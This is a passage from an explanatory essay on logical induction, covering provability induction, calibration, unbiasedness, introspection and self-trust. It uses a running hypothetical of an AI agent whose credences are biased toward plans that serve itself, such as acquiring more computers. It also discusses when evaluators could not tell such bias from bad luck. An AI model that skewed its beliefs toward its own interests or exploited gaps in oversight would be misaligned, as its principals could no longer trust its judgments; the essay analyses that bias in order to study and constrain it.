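A reasoner can get most of this without any insight. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one that starts with credence 0 in every sentence, searches through all possible proofs, and raises its credence in a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit, it has credence 1 in exactly the provable sentences. It isn't quite coherent, because if the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the reasoner gives 0 to both the sentence and its negation. But Demski's 2012 algorithm was already computable and fully coherent in the limit.

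Coherence in the limit does not constrain what a reasoner believes in the meantime. Suppose a slow program, prg, takes a number and outputs a number. A reasoner could have credence 1 in both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" until the program finished, then correct itself and still be coherent in the limit. But an AI agent that has to choose a plan before a simulation finishes cannot use the credences it will have afterwards. An agent judged only by its limiting credences could also count as reasonable while keeping every convenient belief until a proof refuted it.

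Waiting for proof before believing anything doesn't solve the problem either. Levine discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove a suitable statement about that program. If FairBot can't find a proof within its computing limit, it doesn't cooperate, however likely the statement looks.

A substantive standard must therefore ask for good credences before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues use sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … to express this. A market assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to such a sequence in a timely manner if, for every ε above zero, there is a day N such that

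|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N.

In other words, the reasoner gives the nth sentence about the right probability by day n, with finitely many exceptions for any margin of error. Both sequences must be efficiently computable, in the same sense as traders. N can be arbitrarily late under this definition.

### A program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2

Suppose that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 whatever number it receives, but the theory cannot prove this as a general rule. Suppose also that its running time grows so fast that the deductive process settles the output of prg(n) only on day 2ⁿ. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2".

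Each φₙ has a proof, because one can run the program on n and look at the output. Each is also easy to write down, since only n changes. The sentences therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, even though checking them takes longer and longer.

By the Provability Induction theorem, the reasoner's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 for every sequence of this kind, and 0 for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the theory refutes. If the reasoner has learned the pattern by day 20, it is nearly certain on that day that prg(20) is 0, 1 or 2, although the program won't finish until day 1,048,576. The theorem would still hold if the program were far slower.

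Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing φₙ at 80 cents on day n. A trader buys a share of φ₅ on day 5 and waits. On day 32 the deductive process settles φ₅, the share is worth a dollar, and the trader is 20 cents ahead. The trader then buys a share of φ₃₂, which takes until day 4,294,967,296 to settle, and so on. The gains come more and more slowly, but their total grows without limit, and the trader never risks more than its first 80 cents. The naive reasoner that starts with credence 0 in everything does even worse, since it gives away shares in theorems.

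The trader must also detect when a bet has been settled, but a full check might take longer than it is allowed on a given day. So each day it runs the check for a limited number of steps, and counts the bet as open until a check finishes in time. This may delay its detection of a win, but it always detects the win eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to keep the proof simple, and note that a more sophisticated one could exploit the same mistake faster.

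Nothing here requires the trader to understand prg. It simply bets on the pattern every time, and the pattern happens to hold. Other traders bet on patterns that keep failing, and run up against their loss limits. The reasoner thus learns from past cases without any proof of the general rule. (Its credence in the rule itself is a separate matter, since no proof will ever settle it.)

Like other learning from past cases, this can go wrong. If prg output a 3 for the number one million and nowhere else, the reasoner might well be almost certain of something false on day one million. That confidence would be hard to call unreasonable if the reasoner couldn't have worked out anything by then that pointed to the exception. The assistant who bought apples made the same kind of mistake.

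Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of results from Srinivasa Ramanujan, often without rigorous proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next ones, even if their proofs were far beyond him. Ramanujan corresponds to an efficient program that produces the sentences. In a talk abstract, Critch (2016), who co-developed the theory, writes that the statements have to be "easy to write down", though they can be hard to prove.

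The choice of day n for the nth sentence does not limit the reasoner to learning one sentence a day. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, it can also efficiently list only the odd-numbered ones or only the even-numbered ones. The reasoner learns both sequences in a timely manner, so it eventually learns the original at two sentences a day. The same argument works for the sentences numbered n², so if the reasoner has learned that pattern by day 100, it has a credence close to 1 in sentence 10,000 by then.

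In their shorter 2017 presentation, Garrabrant and colleagues apply these ideas to the halting problem. Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. But if an efficiently computable sequence contains only programs that stop, the reasoner learns to expect the nth one to stop by day n, however long it will run. If none of the programs in the sequence ever stops, the theory may be unable to prove this, but the reasoner still learns not to expect the nth program to stop within f(n) steps, for any computable function f, because one can check each claim by running the program for f(n) steps.

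### Keeping what it has learned

Provability Induction leaves open whether the reasoner might be nearly certain of φ₂₀ on day 20 but lose confidence by day 5,000, long before the program finishes. The Persistence of Knowledge theorem limits such lapses. If the limiting prices P∞(φₙ) approach an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities pₙ as n grows, then the largest gap between pₙ and the price of φₙ on day n or any later day shrinks to zero. For prg, every pₙ is 1, so when n is large the price of φₙ stays close to a dollar from day n onwards.

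If the prices kept dipping, a trader could look through the first k sentences on each day k, buy the underpriced ones, and sell them all once their prices had recovered.

Preemptive Learning is a theorem about cases where no efficient program can write down the limiting probabilities. One likely example is the sequence "the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7". Each sentence's price eventually goes to 0 or 1, but no known method can efficiently predict which. Suppose, however, that before each digit is known the reasoner always comes round to a price of 10 cents at some point. Then for large n its price is already close to 10 cents on day n. (Whether it does come round to 10 cents is a question about how it treats unpredictable sequences.) The theorem has two halves, the first of which is

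lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (sup Pₘ(φₙ) over all m ≥ n).

The expression in brackets is the highest price φₙ reaches on day n or later, or the level that its later prices approach from below. The "lim inf" of a sequence is the lowest level that it keeps returning to or approaching. So if every φₙ later reaches a price of at least p, the price on day n can't keep falling short of p by a fixed amount. If it did, a trader could buy φₙ on day n and sell when the price rose, without waiting for a proof. The other half similarly prevents the price on day n from staying too high when it always falls later.

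Convergence follows as a special case. If every sentence in the sequence is the same φ, the left side is the lowest level that its price keeps returning to, and the right side is the highest. The two are equal, so the price converges.

Suppose an agent considers a new plan each day and starts with a convenient credence of 0.9 that the plan will serve its principal, but more thought always lowers it to 0.3 or less. By the second half of the theorem, if an efficient program can list the claims about the plans, an agent that meets the criterion can do this only finitely many times. It eventually has to start with the lower credence that it would reach anyway.

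Proving these theorems takes more than a trader that buys low and sells high, because such a trader can go broke on investments that are certain to pay. Suppose it invests a dollar every day, and the dollar invested on day n returns two dollars on day 4n. By day 100 it has spent 100 dollars and received only 50. By day 1,000 it is 500 dollars down. Its losses keep growing without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market.

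Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a trader that limits its open investments to a total of at most one share. It scales down each new investment to fit, and frees up room when an old one is sure to end in profit. They conclude that no efficient method can keep finding substantial investments with a guaranteed return above some fixed percentage.

### Learning how sentences are related

Provability Induction doesn't apply to the separate claims "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2", unless the output follows some simple pattern. But exactly one of the three is true for each n, so their probabilities ought to sum to 1. A further theorem guarantees that the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any fixed number of efficiently computable sequences of sentences, if the theory proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true.

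Suppose the prices on day n are 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.20. When the program finishes, exactly one of the three shares pays a dollar, so the trader keeps 20 cents whichever it is. If the prices summed to 80 cents, the trader would buy one share of each instead.

If two claims can't both be true but could both be false, like "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1", their prices sum to at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero. This rules out the reasoner that was certain of both until the program finished, if it keeps making that mistake for successive values of n.

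These are special cases of a theorem about linear inequalities between the truth values of sentences, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. If an efficient program can list the inequalities, the reasoner's prices on day n come to satisfy the nth inequality, with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, suppose that whenever a second program, helper, reports an error on n, prg(n) is 0. Then the price of "prg(n) = 0" on day n can't keep falling noticeably below the price of "helper(n) reports an error".

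In another of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which. The reasoner learns to make the seven prices sum to about 3. The price of a refuted sentence may drop to zero, and the price of another may rise because a likely sentence seems to imply it, but the total stays near 3.

A reasoner that had not noticed such a relation could still pass Hacking's test, but it would fail the logical induction criterion if an efficiently computable trader could keep profiting from the oversight.

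## Calibration and freedom from detectable bias

Provability Induction covers patterns that hold without exception, such as a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but many questions follow no such pattern. An agent might test its plans in slow simulations and find that about a third of them work, with no quick way to tell which. The usual test of credences in such cases is calibration. A reasoner is well calibrated if, among the sentences to which it gives a credence near p, a fraction of about p are true. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a reasoner isn't particularly reliable if 80 percent of the things it calls 30 percent likely happen.

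A reasoner can cheat on a calibration test. Suppose it gives credence 0.8 to 100 sentences, of which only 60 are true. It then gives 0.8 to another 100 sentences that it knows are true, such as "1 + 1 = 2". Now 160 of the 200 sentences are true, or 80 percent, so it appears perfectly calibrated even though the first hundred credences are still too high and the second hundred are much too low.

A reasoner's confidence in its own calibration is also weak evidence that it is well calibrated. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) cites a theorem by the statistician A. P. Dawid that a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, so a Bayesian reasoner with convenient beliefs would be as sure of its calibration as any other.

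### Choosing which cases count

An agent can be well calibrated overall and still make both honest and self-serving errors. Suppose an agent considers one plan a day, and a slow simulation later settles whether the plan would have saved the agent's principal any money. The agent gives every plan a credence of 0.5, and half of them succeed, so its calibration is perfect. But half of the plans would also bring the agent more computers, and only 30 percent of those succeed, compared with 70 percent of the rest, so the agent is too optimistic about the plans that benefit it.

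This agent lacks the stronger property of unbiasedness. A reasoner is unbiased if no efficient method can pick out a subsequence of sentences on which its credences are predictably too high or too low. Checking whether a plan includes new computers is a very simple method, and it picks out a subsequence on which the agent's credences are 20 percentage points too high.

Garrabrant and colleagues use weightings to pick out subsequences of sentences. A weighting gives each day's sentence a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much it counts. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting selects some sentences and leaves out the rest, while fractional weights let sentences count partially. The weights must add up to infinity, which ensures that the selection includes infinitely many sentences.

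Like traders, weightings must be efficiently computable and vary continuously with the reasoner's credences. A weighting can therefore count the days on which the reasoner's credence is above 0.5, provided that the weight increases gradually. For example, the weight could be 0 at a credence of 0.5, a half at 0.505, and 1 at 0.51 or above. A weighting can't select the sentences that turn out false unless an efficient program can identify them.

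The sentences must be decidable, which means that the theory either proves or refutes each of them. Let tᵢ be 1 if it proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes φᵢ. The bias up to day n, under the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, …, is

Biasₙ = Σ wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums over i = 1, …, n.

An agent's bias is its weighted average credence minus the weighted frequency of truth, so it is positive when the agent has been overconfident. The agent's bias is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 if every plan counts equally, but 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if only the plans with new computers count.

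The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem guarantees that, for every efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and every weighting of this kind, the bias of a logical inductor has 0 as a limit point. This means that for any margin, however small, the bias is within that margin of zero on infinitely many days. If the bias converges, it converges to zero. Therefore, the agent with the computers could not continue as it does forever and still meet the criterion, if an efficient program can list the claims about its plans.

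Recurring Calibration follows by choosing weights that count only credences between two numbers a and b, again with blurred edges. As long as the total weight is infinite, the frequency of truth among the selected sentences has a limit point between a and b, and if the frequency converges, its limit is in that range. For example, if a reasoner keeps giving credences between 0.79 and 0.81, and the frequency of truth among those sentences converges, the limit is between 79 and 81 percent.

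### Why the right credences can look wrong

These guarantees may seem oddly weak, since a bias that is near zero on infinitely many days could still be far from zero on most days. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence they call "clusters" to show that this can happen to a reasoner that has done nothing wrong.

The sentences in this sequence come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. The Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, gives the positions of the digits. The first three digits are easy to reach, but the position of the fourth is a number too long to write out. A reasoner that can't predict whether such digits are even should give each sentence a credence of 0.5.

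The tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, and the nine before it contain 111,111,111 in all. Suppose the tenth digit is even, so that every sentence in the tenth cluster is true. By the end of that cluster, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far are true, whatever the earlier digits were. The reasoner has given each of them a probability of 0.5, so its bias is at most −0.4. If the eleventh digit is odd, the next ten billion sentences are all false. By the end of the eleventh cluster, at least 90 percent of the total are false, and the bias is at least 0.4.

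As the frequency of truth moves from one extreme to the other, it has to pass through 50 percent. It does so soon after the two-billionth day and stays between 45 and 55 percent for over 400 million days, about 4 percent of the eleventh cluster. For the rest of the cluster, anyone who knew all the digits and checked the reasoner's calibration would find it terrible. If the next digit is also odd, the frequency doesn't return to 50 percent in that cluster.

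To keep its bias near zero throughout, the reasoner would have to shift its credence in the right direction for every new digit, but by assumption it can't predict the digits. A theorem stating that the bias converges to zero here would therefore be false of a reasoner with the right credences.

The criterion does exclude a bias that stays on one side forever. Suppose that, with all sentences counting equally, the average credence was always more than 20 percentage points below the frequency of truth from some early day on. A trader could start on day 1,000 and buy a ten-thousandth of a share in each day's sentence for 10,000 days. By day 10,999, the number of true sentences exceeds the sum of the prices by at least 2,199. The 999 days before the trader started can account for at most 999 of this, which leaves 1,200. At a ten-thousandth of a share per sentence, the trader gains at least 12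 cents on purchases that cost at most a dollar. Other traders could start later, buy smaller amounts for longer, and do about as well. Such a series of traders would contradict the result that no efficient method can keep finding substantial investments with a guaranteed return above some fixed percentage.

The bias therefore can't stay below zero by a fixed amount, and by the same argument with sales instead of purchases, it can't stay above zero by a fixed amount. Each new sentence also changes the bias less as weight accumulates. After a million days with full weight, one more sentence changes it by at most about two millionths. So if the bias keeps moving between positive and negative values, it must keep passing very close to zero, which makes zero a limit point.

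The same difficulty affects anyone who ranks forecasters by their records. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied a forerunner of the clusters example. Forecasters predict one coin toss once, the next ten times, the next a hundred times, and so on, and see each result only after making all their predictions about it. Each prediction is scored by its squared error, so a forecaster who always says 0.5 loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses nothing on heads and a full point on tails. If the tenth coin comes up heads, the gambler has lost at most 111 million points in total, even if every earlier coin was tails, while the forecaster who always says 0.5 has lost 278 million. The gambler has the better record after every coin that comes up heads, which is about half of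 them.

Giving later predictions less weight can make every coin count about equally, but the problem returns for a sequence whose clusters grow much faster, such as 10 to the power 10ᵏ. Adjusting the weights to each new sequence would amount to building in the answer. The three researchers instead compared forecasters only on predictions made after feedback on the previous one, so the gambler can bet only once on each coin.

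Another possible remedy is to test conditional credences. Once a reasoner is told that one sentence in a cluster is true, it should be certain of the others, so the test would not count the same digit a billion times. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this remedy because a reasoner usually needs its unconditional credence in a sentence, and can't reliably recover it from the conditional ones. Forty earlier sentences can be true or false in more than a trillion combinations, and small errors in the credences for these combinations could add up to a useless answer.

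### What feedback adds

Unbiasedness From Feedback gives full convergence by using the same idea of waiting for results. It relies on a deferral function, which assigns a later day to each day. A program can compute the later day in time polynomial in that day's number, which roughly means the program can identify the day by the time that day arrives.

If f is such a function and its values keep increasing, the bias of a logical inductor converges to zero under a weighting that puts weight only on days f(1), f(2), f(3), …, provided the gaps between these days are long enough for feedback. This means that a program can determine whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in at most some fixed multiple of f(n + 1) steps.

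Suppose the nth sentence is "prg(n) = 0" and running prg on n takes about 2ⁿ steps. If a weighting counts every day, the reasoner must give its credence about prg(17) long before it can know prg(16). But a weighting can count only days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. By day 65,536, the reasoner has had time to run prg on 16. On this subsequence, the gap between the average credence and the frequency of truth must shrink to zero in the limit.

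The proof uses a trader that bets a fixed fraction of its wealth. Suppose the reasoner prices the selected sentences at 50 cents, but 60 percent of them are true. The trader starts with one dollar and buys a tenth of a share of each sentence for every dollar it has. A true sentence raises its wealth by 5 percent, and a false one lowers it by 5 percent. The trader has about $2.40 after 100 sentences, 60 of them true, and more than $6,000 after 1,000. On each appointed day it sells what it bought on the previous appointed day, since by then the price has nearly reached a dollar or zero.

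This trader can never lose more than its first dollar, because it only bets a fraction of what it has left. If the reasoner overcorrects, the trader may lose most of its winnings. But the bias is an average over all the sentences selected so far, so if it keeps returning to −0.1, it does so over ever more bets, and the trader's wealth reaches a new high each time. That is enough to exploit the market, even if the trader doesn't keep its gains.

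With the clusters, the trader can't build up its winnings in this way. It would have to place a billion bets on one digit before learning the result of any of them, so it could lose them all at once. To get feedback, a weighting would have to count one sentence, wait until there had been time to compute its digit, and then count a sentence from a later cluster. The waits would be enormous, but every counted sentence would depend on a new digit, and the bias on this subsequence would go to zero.

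In Kusum's setting, an idealised predictor forecasts a sequence of bits one at a time, seeing each bit before forecasting the next. The predictor can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. On every sequence of bits, the predictor's weighted bias converges to zero for every computable way of weighting forecasts by their probability, as long as the total weight is infinite. The proof turns a betting strategy that multiplies wealth into a rival predictor. The idealised predictor never falls behind such a rival by more than a fixed amount, so the strategy can't keep multiplying wealth.

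The timing of results therefore matters for an agent that acts for a principal. If the agent learns the outcome of each plan before it considers another of the same kind, a lasting bias in its credences towards its own interests would violate the criterion. If it must judge a million plans before the first result comes in, its credences about all of them may be far off in the same direction, and an observer might be unable to tell from the results whether the agent was biased or unlucky.

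### Far digits of π

Unbiasedness concerns averages and leaves open what credence a reasoner should give when it can find no pattern. Preemptive Learning leaves the same gap, since it does not show that a reasoner eventually assigns a credence of 0.1 to "the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7".

Before logical induction, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) worked on this question in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They considered a sequence of powers of 3 that begins with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s, and we will probably never know its first digit. By Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of the numbers in many naturally occurring lists begin with a 1. They argued that 0.301 is therefore the only reasonable probability to give quickly that one of these giant numbers begins with a 1. A program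 could pass this test by having 0.301 built in, so they also required it to find the right frequency for any sequence of answers that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. They gave an algorithm that does this, but did not know whether a method could also have credences that converge to a coherent limit. A logical inductor's credences do converge to one, and it has a similar ability to learn frequencies.

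Stating that ability requires a definition of what it means for a sequence to look random, even though every sentence in it is either true or false. In logical induction, a sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted frequency of truth converges to p under every allowed weighting. Whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on the reasoner, because the weightings may use the reasoner's prices, which represent its credences. If a sequence is pseudorandom, no efficient rule, even one that uses those credences, can pick out a subsequence on which truths are more or less common than p. A sequence of actual coin tosses would have this property with probability 1.

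By the Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies theorem, a logical inductor assigns probability p to any efficiently computable sequence of this kind in a timely manner. Suppose the digits in position 2ⁿ are pseudorandom and one in ten is a 7. The inductor's credence on day n that the digit in position 2ⁿ is a 7 then approaches 0.1. Its credence for a given digit stays at about 0.1 until it learns something relevant, and goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles the digit.

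If the price kept falling to 5 cents, a trader could buy whenever it was clearly below 10 cents, while never holding more than one share in total on sentences that had not yet been settled. The amounts it buys form an allowed weighting, so by the definition of pseudorandomness one in ten of its shares pays a dollar in the long run. The trader pays less than 10 cents for each share, so its winnings grow without limit. The definition has to cover weightings that depend on prices because the trader uses prices to decide when to buy.

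Provability Induction is a special case. A sequence of theorems has a truth frequency of 1 under every weighting, so the reasoner's credences in them must approach 1.

The example of π assumes that no efficient method can predict its digits at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If there were one, a credence of 0.1 would be wrong, and the reasoner would have to learn the better method. A proof that π is normal in base 10 would show that every digit, and every block of digits, appears as often as it would in a random string. Billions of known digits fit this pattern, but Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants*, a page in a library of formally stated conjectures, lists whether π is normal in any base as an open problem. Even a proof of normality wouldn't be enough, because it would concern the digits as a whole, and the positions in the example are so sparse that a normal number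 could have a 7 in every one of them.

The clusters are not pseudorandom under this definition, because the frequency of truth doesn't converge when every sentence is included. A more general theorem covers them by considering only patient weightings. A weighting is patient if, for some deferral function f, the total weight it gives to the days from n to f(n) never exceeds a fixed limit. It therefore can't put a billion units of weight on a single cluster before the result is available. If the far digits are even half the time on every subsequence that a patient weighting selects, the reasoner's credence in the nth sentence approaches 0.5, which is the right credence even during the long periods when its record looks terrible.

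The general theorem also covers cases where the right probability changes from day to day. If the nth sentence is "the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is smaller than the last digit of n", the credence should be about 0.7 on day 57 and 0.2 on day 62. Under the same assumption about the digits, the reasoner learns to follow this pattern.

### From sequences to single credences

All these theorems concern efficiently computable sequences of decidable sentences. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, there is no truth value to compare with the credence, so the sentence can't count toward the bias. If no efficient program can list a family of sentences, the reasoner may be wrong about the whole family. The claims that an agent will later find it was wrong about are such a family, unless they share a feature that a program can recognise in advance.

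The theorems also don't constrain any individual credence. On day 50, a reasoner could give a credence of 0.9 to "the digit of π in position 2⁵⁰ is a 7" for no reason and still meet the criterion. The theorems concern limits, which no finite number of bad credences can change, so a finite record of the kind that evaluators collect from AI models can't by itself violate them. Anyone who wants to show that an agent's confidence in one plan was merely convenient has to find a family of similar plans, describe it in a way that an efficient program could apply beforehand, and show that the agent would keep making the same mistake.

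## Knowing and trusting its own beliefs

An agent often has to choose between acting now and thinking for longer. The better choice depends on how confident it already is and on what it expects to conclude later, so the agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs. A market can represent such beliefs because a program calculates its prices. Any formal language that can describe programs can therefore express claims like "the price of φ on day 100 is above 70 cents", and the reasoner prices these claims like any others. The theorems below assume that the reasoner's theory can represent every computable function, as Peano arithmetic can.

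### Expected values from prices

Prices attach to sentences, which are true or false, but an agent that weighs outcomes also needs to estimate quantities. Suppose a slow simulation will report what fraction of a budget some plan would save. The program already fixes this number, but the reasoner hasn't had time to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a quantity a logically uncertain variable, meaning a description that the theory proves to fit exactly one number. They restrict themselves to numbers from 0 to 1 and define the expectation of X, with precision k, as an average of k prices:

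E(X) = [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k−1)/k")] / k

With k = 4, suppose the reasoner has credence 0.9 that the plan saves something, 0.7 that it saves more than a quarter of the budget, 0.4 that it saves more than half, and 0.2 that it saves more than three quarters. Its expectation is 2.2/4 = 0.55. If the simulation then outputs 0.6, the first three claims are true and the fourth is false, so the expectation becomes 0.75, which is 0.6 rounded up to the next quarter. The rounding error is at most 1/k. Garrabrant and colleagues set k equal to n on day n, so the error shrinks to zero.

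An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1. A more obvious method, multiplying the lower end of each interval by the credence that X falls in it and adding up the results, can give an estimate above 1, although X can't exceed 1. For example, a reasoner that has not yet realised that X has only one value might have credence 0.9 in "X is between a half and three quarters" and also in "X is above three quarters". These two claims alone would contribute 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125.

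These expectations converge, and versions of the earlier theorems about learning and unbiasedness apply to them. If an agent kept overestimating how much of the budget its self-serving plans would save, it would violate the criterion under the same conditions as an agent that was overconfident about yes-or-no claims.

### Reading its own prices

On each day n, let the reasoner price the claim "today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents". By the Introspection theorem, it learns to get such claims right. The theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, with bounds aₙ and bₙ that may depend on the prices, and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

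- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If φₙ costs 70 cents, the reasoner is nearly certain that its price is between 60 and 80 cents, and if φₙ costs 90 cents, the reasoner is nearly certain that its price is outside that range. Otherwise a trader could compare the price of φₙ with the price of the claim about it, bet on that claim, and wait for the deductive process to confirm what the price of φₙ had been. A trader's bets must vary continuously with prices, so it can't bet reliably when φₙ costs almost exactly 60 cents, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a single claim on a single day, since the reasoner may not yet have learned how that claim relates to its prices.

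Introspection helps an agent report its credences, but it doesn't make them reasonable. An agent could know exactly how confident it is that its principal most wants it to have more computers, even if that credence is an unreasonable 0.99.

### A sentence about its own price

A reasoner that can describe its own prices also has to deal with sentences that contradict them. An earlier example was χₙ, the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", which is true if the price that day is 30 cents and false if it is 70 cents. Gödel showed how to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.

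By the Paradox Resistance theorem, the price of χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the price repeatedly fell clearly below 50 cents, traders would profit by buying, and if it repeatedly rose clearly above, they would profit by selling. They gain almost nothing when the price is very close to 50 cents, because they can see it only with finite precision. For example, the continuous trader from before shifts smoothly from buying one share at 49 cents to selling one at 51 cents. At 49.9 cents it buys a tenth of a share and gains about 5 cents. At 49.999 cents it buys a thousandth of a share and gains about a twentieth of a cent.

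If this were the only trader, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues would limit its gain on day 10 to 1/1,024 of a dollar, so the price that day would have to be within about 0.002 cents of 50. A trader can react more steeply on later days, but continuity ensures the algorithm can still find a suitable price.

Whether χₙ is true then depends on which side of 50 cents the price falls, perhaps by a billionth of a cent. Anyone with enough computing power can work this out afterwards, but no efficient trader can keep profiting by guessing beforehand. The theorem holds for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price approaches 80 cents, and Recurring Unbiasedness implies that the frequency of true sentences, if it converges, converges to 80 percent.

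Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. Becoming confident in the claim makes it false, and coming to doubt it makes it true. This pushes your credence so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it below that threshold.

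### What it expects to think later

A reasoner who follows the probability rules can't expect evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer must already believe it. If the evidence is equally likely to raise their credence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3, their credence today must be the average, 0.6.

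A logical inductor also changes its mind by thinking, without any new observations, but it learns to satisfy a similar condition. Let m be the later day that a deferral function assigns to day n. The theorem on Expected Future Expectations states that, for any efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables Xₙ,

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)"),

where ≈ means that the difference goes to zero as n grows. The reasoner's expectation today is about equal to what it expects its later expectation to be. No Expected Net Update is the corresponding theorem for sentences:

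Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)").

Suppose that φₙ costs 60 cents today, but the reasoner expects it to cost 80 cents on day m. A trader buys a share of φₙ for 60 cents. It also sells a hundredth of a share in each of the claims "the price of φₙ on day m is above 0 cents", "above 1 cent", and so on up to "above 99 cents". By the definition of expectation, this bundle sells for about 80 cents. The bundle will pay its buyer φₙ's day-m price, rounded up to a whole cent. On day m the trader sells its share of φₙ, which covers what it owes on the bundle to within a cent. It keeps at least 19 cents, whatever the price is.

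Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss agents with principals, but their theorem rules out one kind of convenient belief. An agent that meets the criterion can't keep giving 0.9 credence to the claim that each day's plan serves its principal while expecting more thought to lower that credence to 0.4. Preemptive Learning also rules out wrongly expecting the credence to stay at 0.9 if more thought lowers it every time.

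### Trusting a later credence

No Expected Net Update concerns only averages, so a reasoner could satisfy it while regarding its later beliefs as noise. Suppose it has credence 0.5 in φ and expects a random disturbance to change this to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, regardless of whether φ is true. The average is still 0.5, but learning that its later credence will be 0.9 would give it no reason to raise its current credence in φ.

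The Self-Trust theorem excludes this. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let gₙ be 0 if the later credence Pₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ, with a straight-line rise in between. Then

Eₙ("1(φₙ) × gₙ") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("gₙ"),

where ≳ means that the left side falls short of the right by at most an error that goes to zero. The factor gₙ is a blurred version of "my later credence will exceed pₙ". Dividing both sides by its expectation gives the rough reading that, supposing its later credence in a claim will exceed p, the reasoner now gives the claim a credence of at least about p.

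The reasoner with the random disturbance fails this test. With p at 0.85, it expects g to be 0.5, so the right side is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. Because it thinks the disturbance has nothing to do with the truth of φ, the left side is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The reasoner can trust its later credence in a claim it now considers unlikely. Suppose it has credence 0.2 in φ and credence 0.1 that its later credence in φ will exceed 0.95. Ignoring the blur, self-trust requires it to have credence of at least about 0.095 that φ is true and its later credence will exceed 0.95. If the reasoner becomes nearly certain that its later credence will not exceed p, both sides of the formula approach zero, and the theorem no longer constrains what it would believe on the supposition that its later credence will exceed p.

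The blur is necessary because of paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so a reasoner who supposes this should give the sentence a credence near zero. A version of the theorem with a sharp cut-off would instead require a credence of about 0.5, and would be false. With the blurred condition, a later credence barely above 0.5 gets almost no weight. The reasoner can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise that they will go wrong on a paradox. In their shorter presentation, Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as giving today's reasoner only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs.

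### Why proof alone can't provide self-trust

A system that believed only what it could prove might express trust in itself by proving, for every sentence φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory containing arithmetic can prove this only for sentences φ that it can already prove. A consistent theory can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" either. That statement amounts to a claim that the theory is consistent, so this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

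Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that acts only when it can prove the action is good. Suppose this agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It knows the successor will have proved that each action it takes is good. To conclude that those actions will be good, the agent has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable, which it can't do in general.

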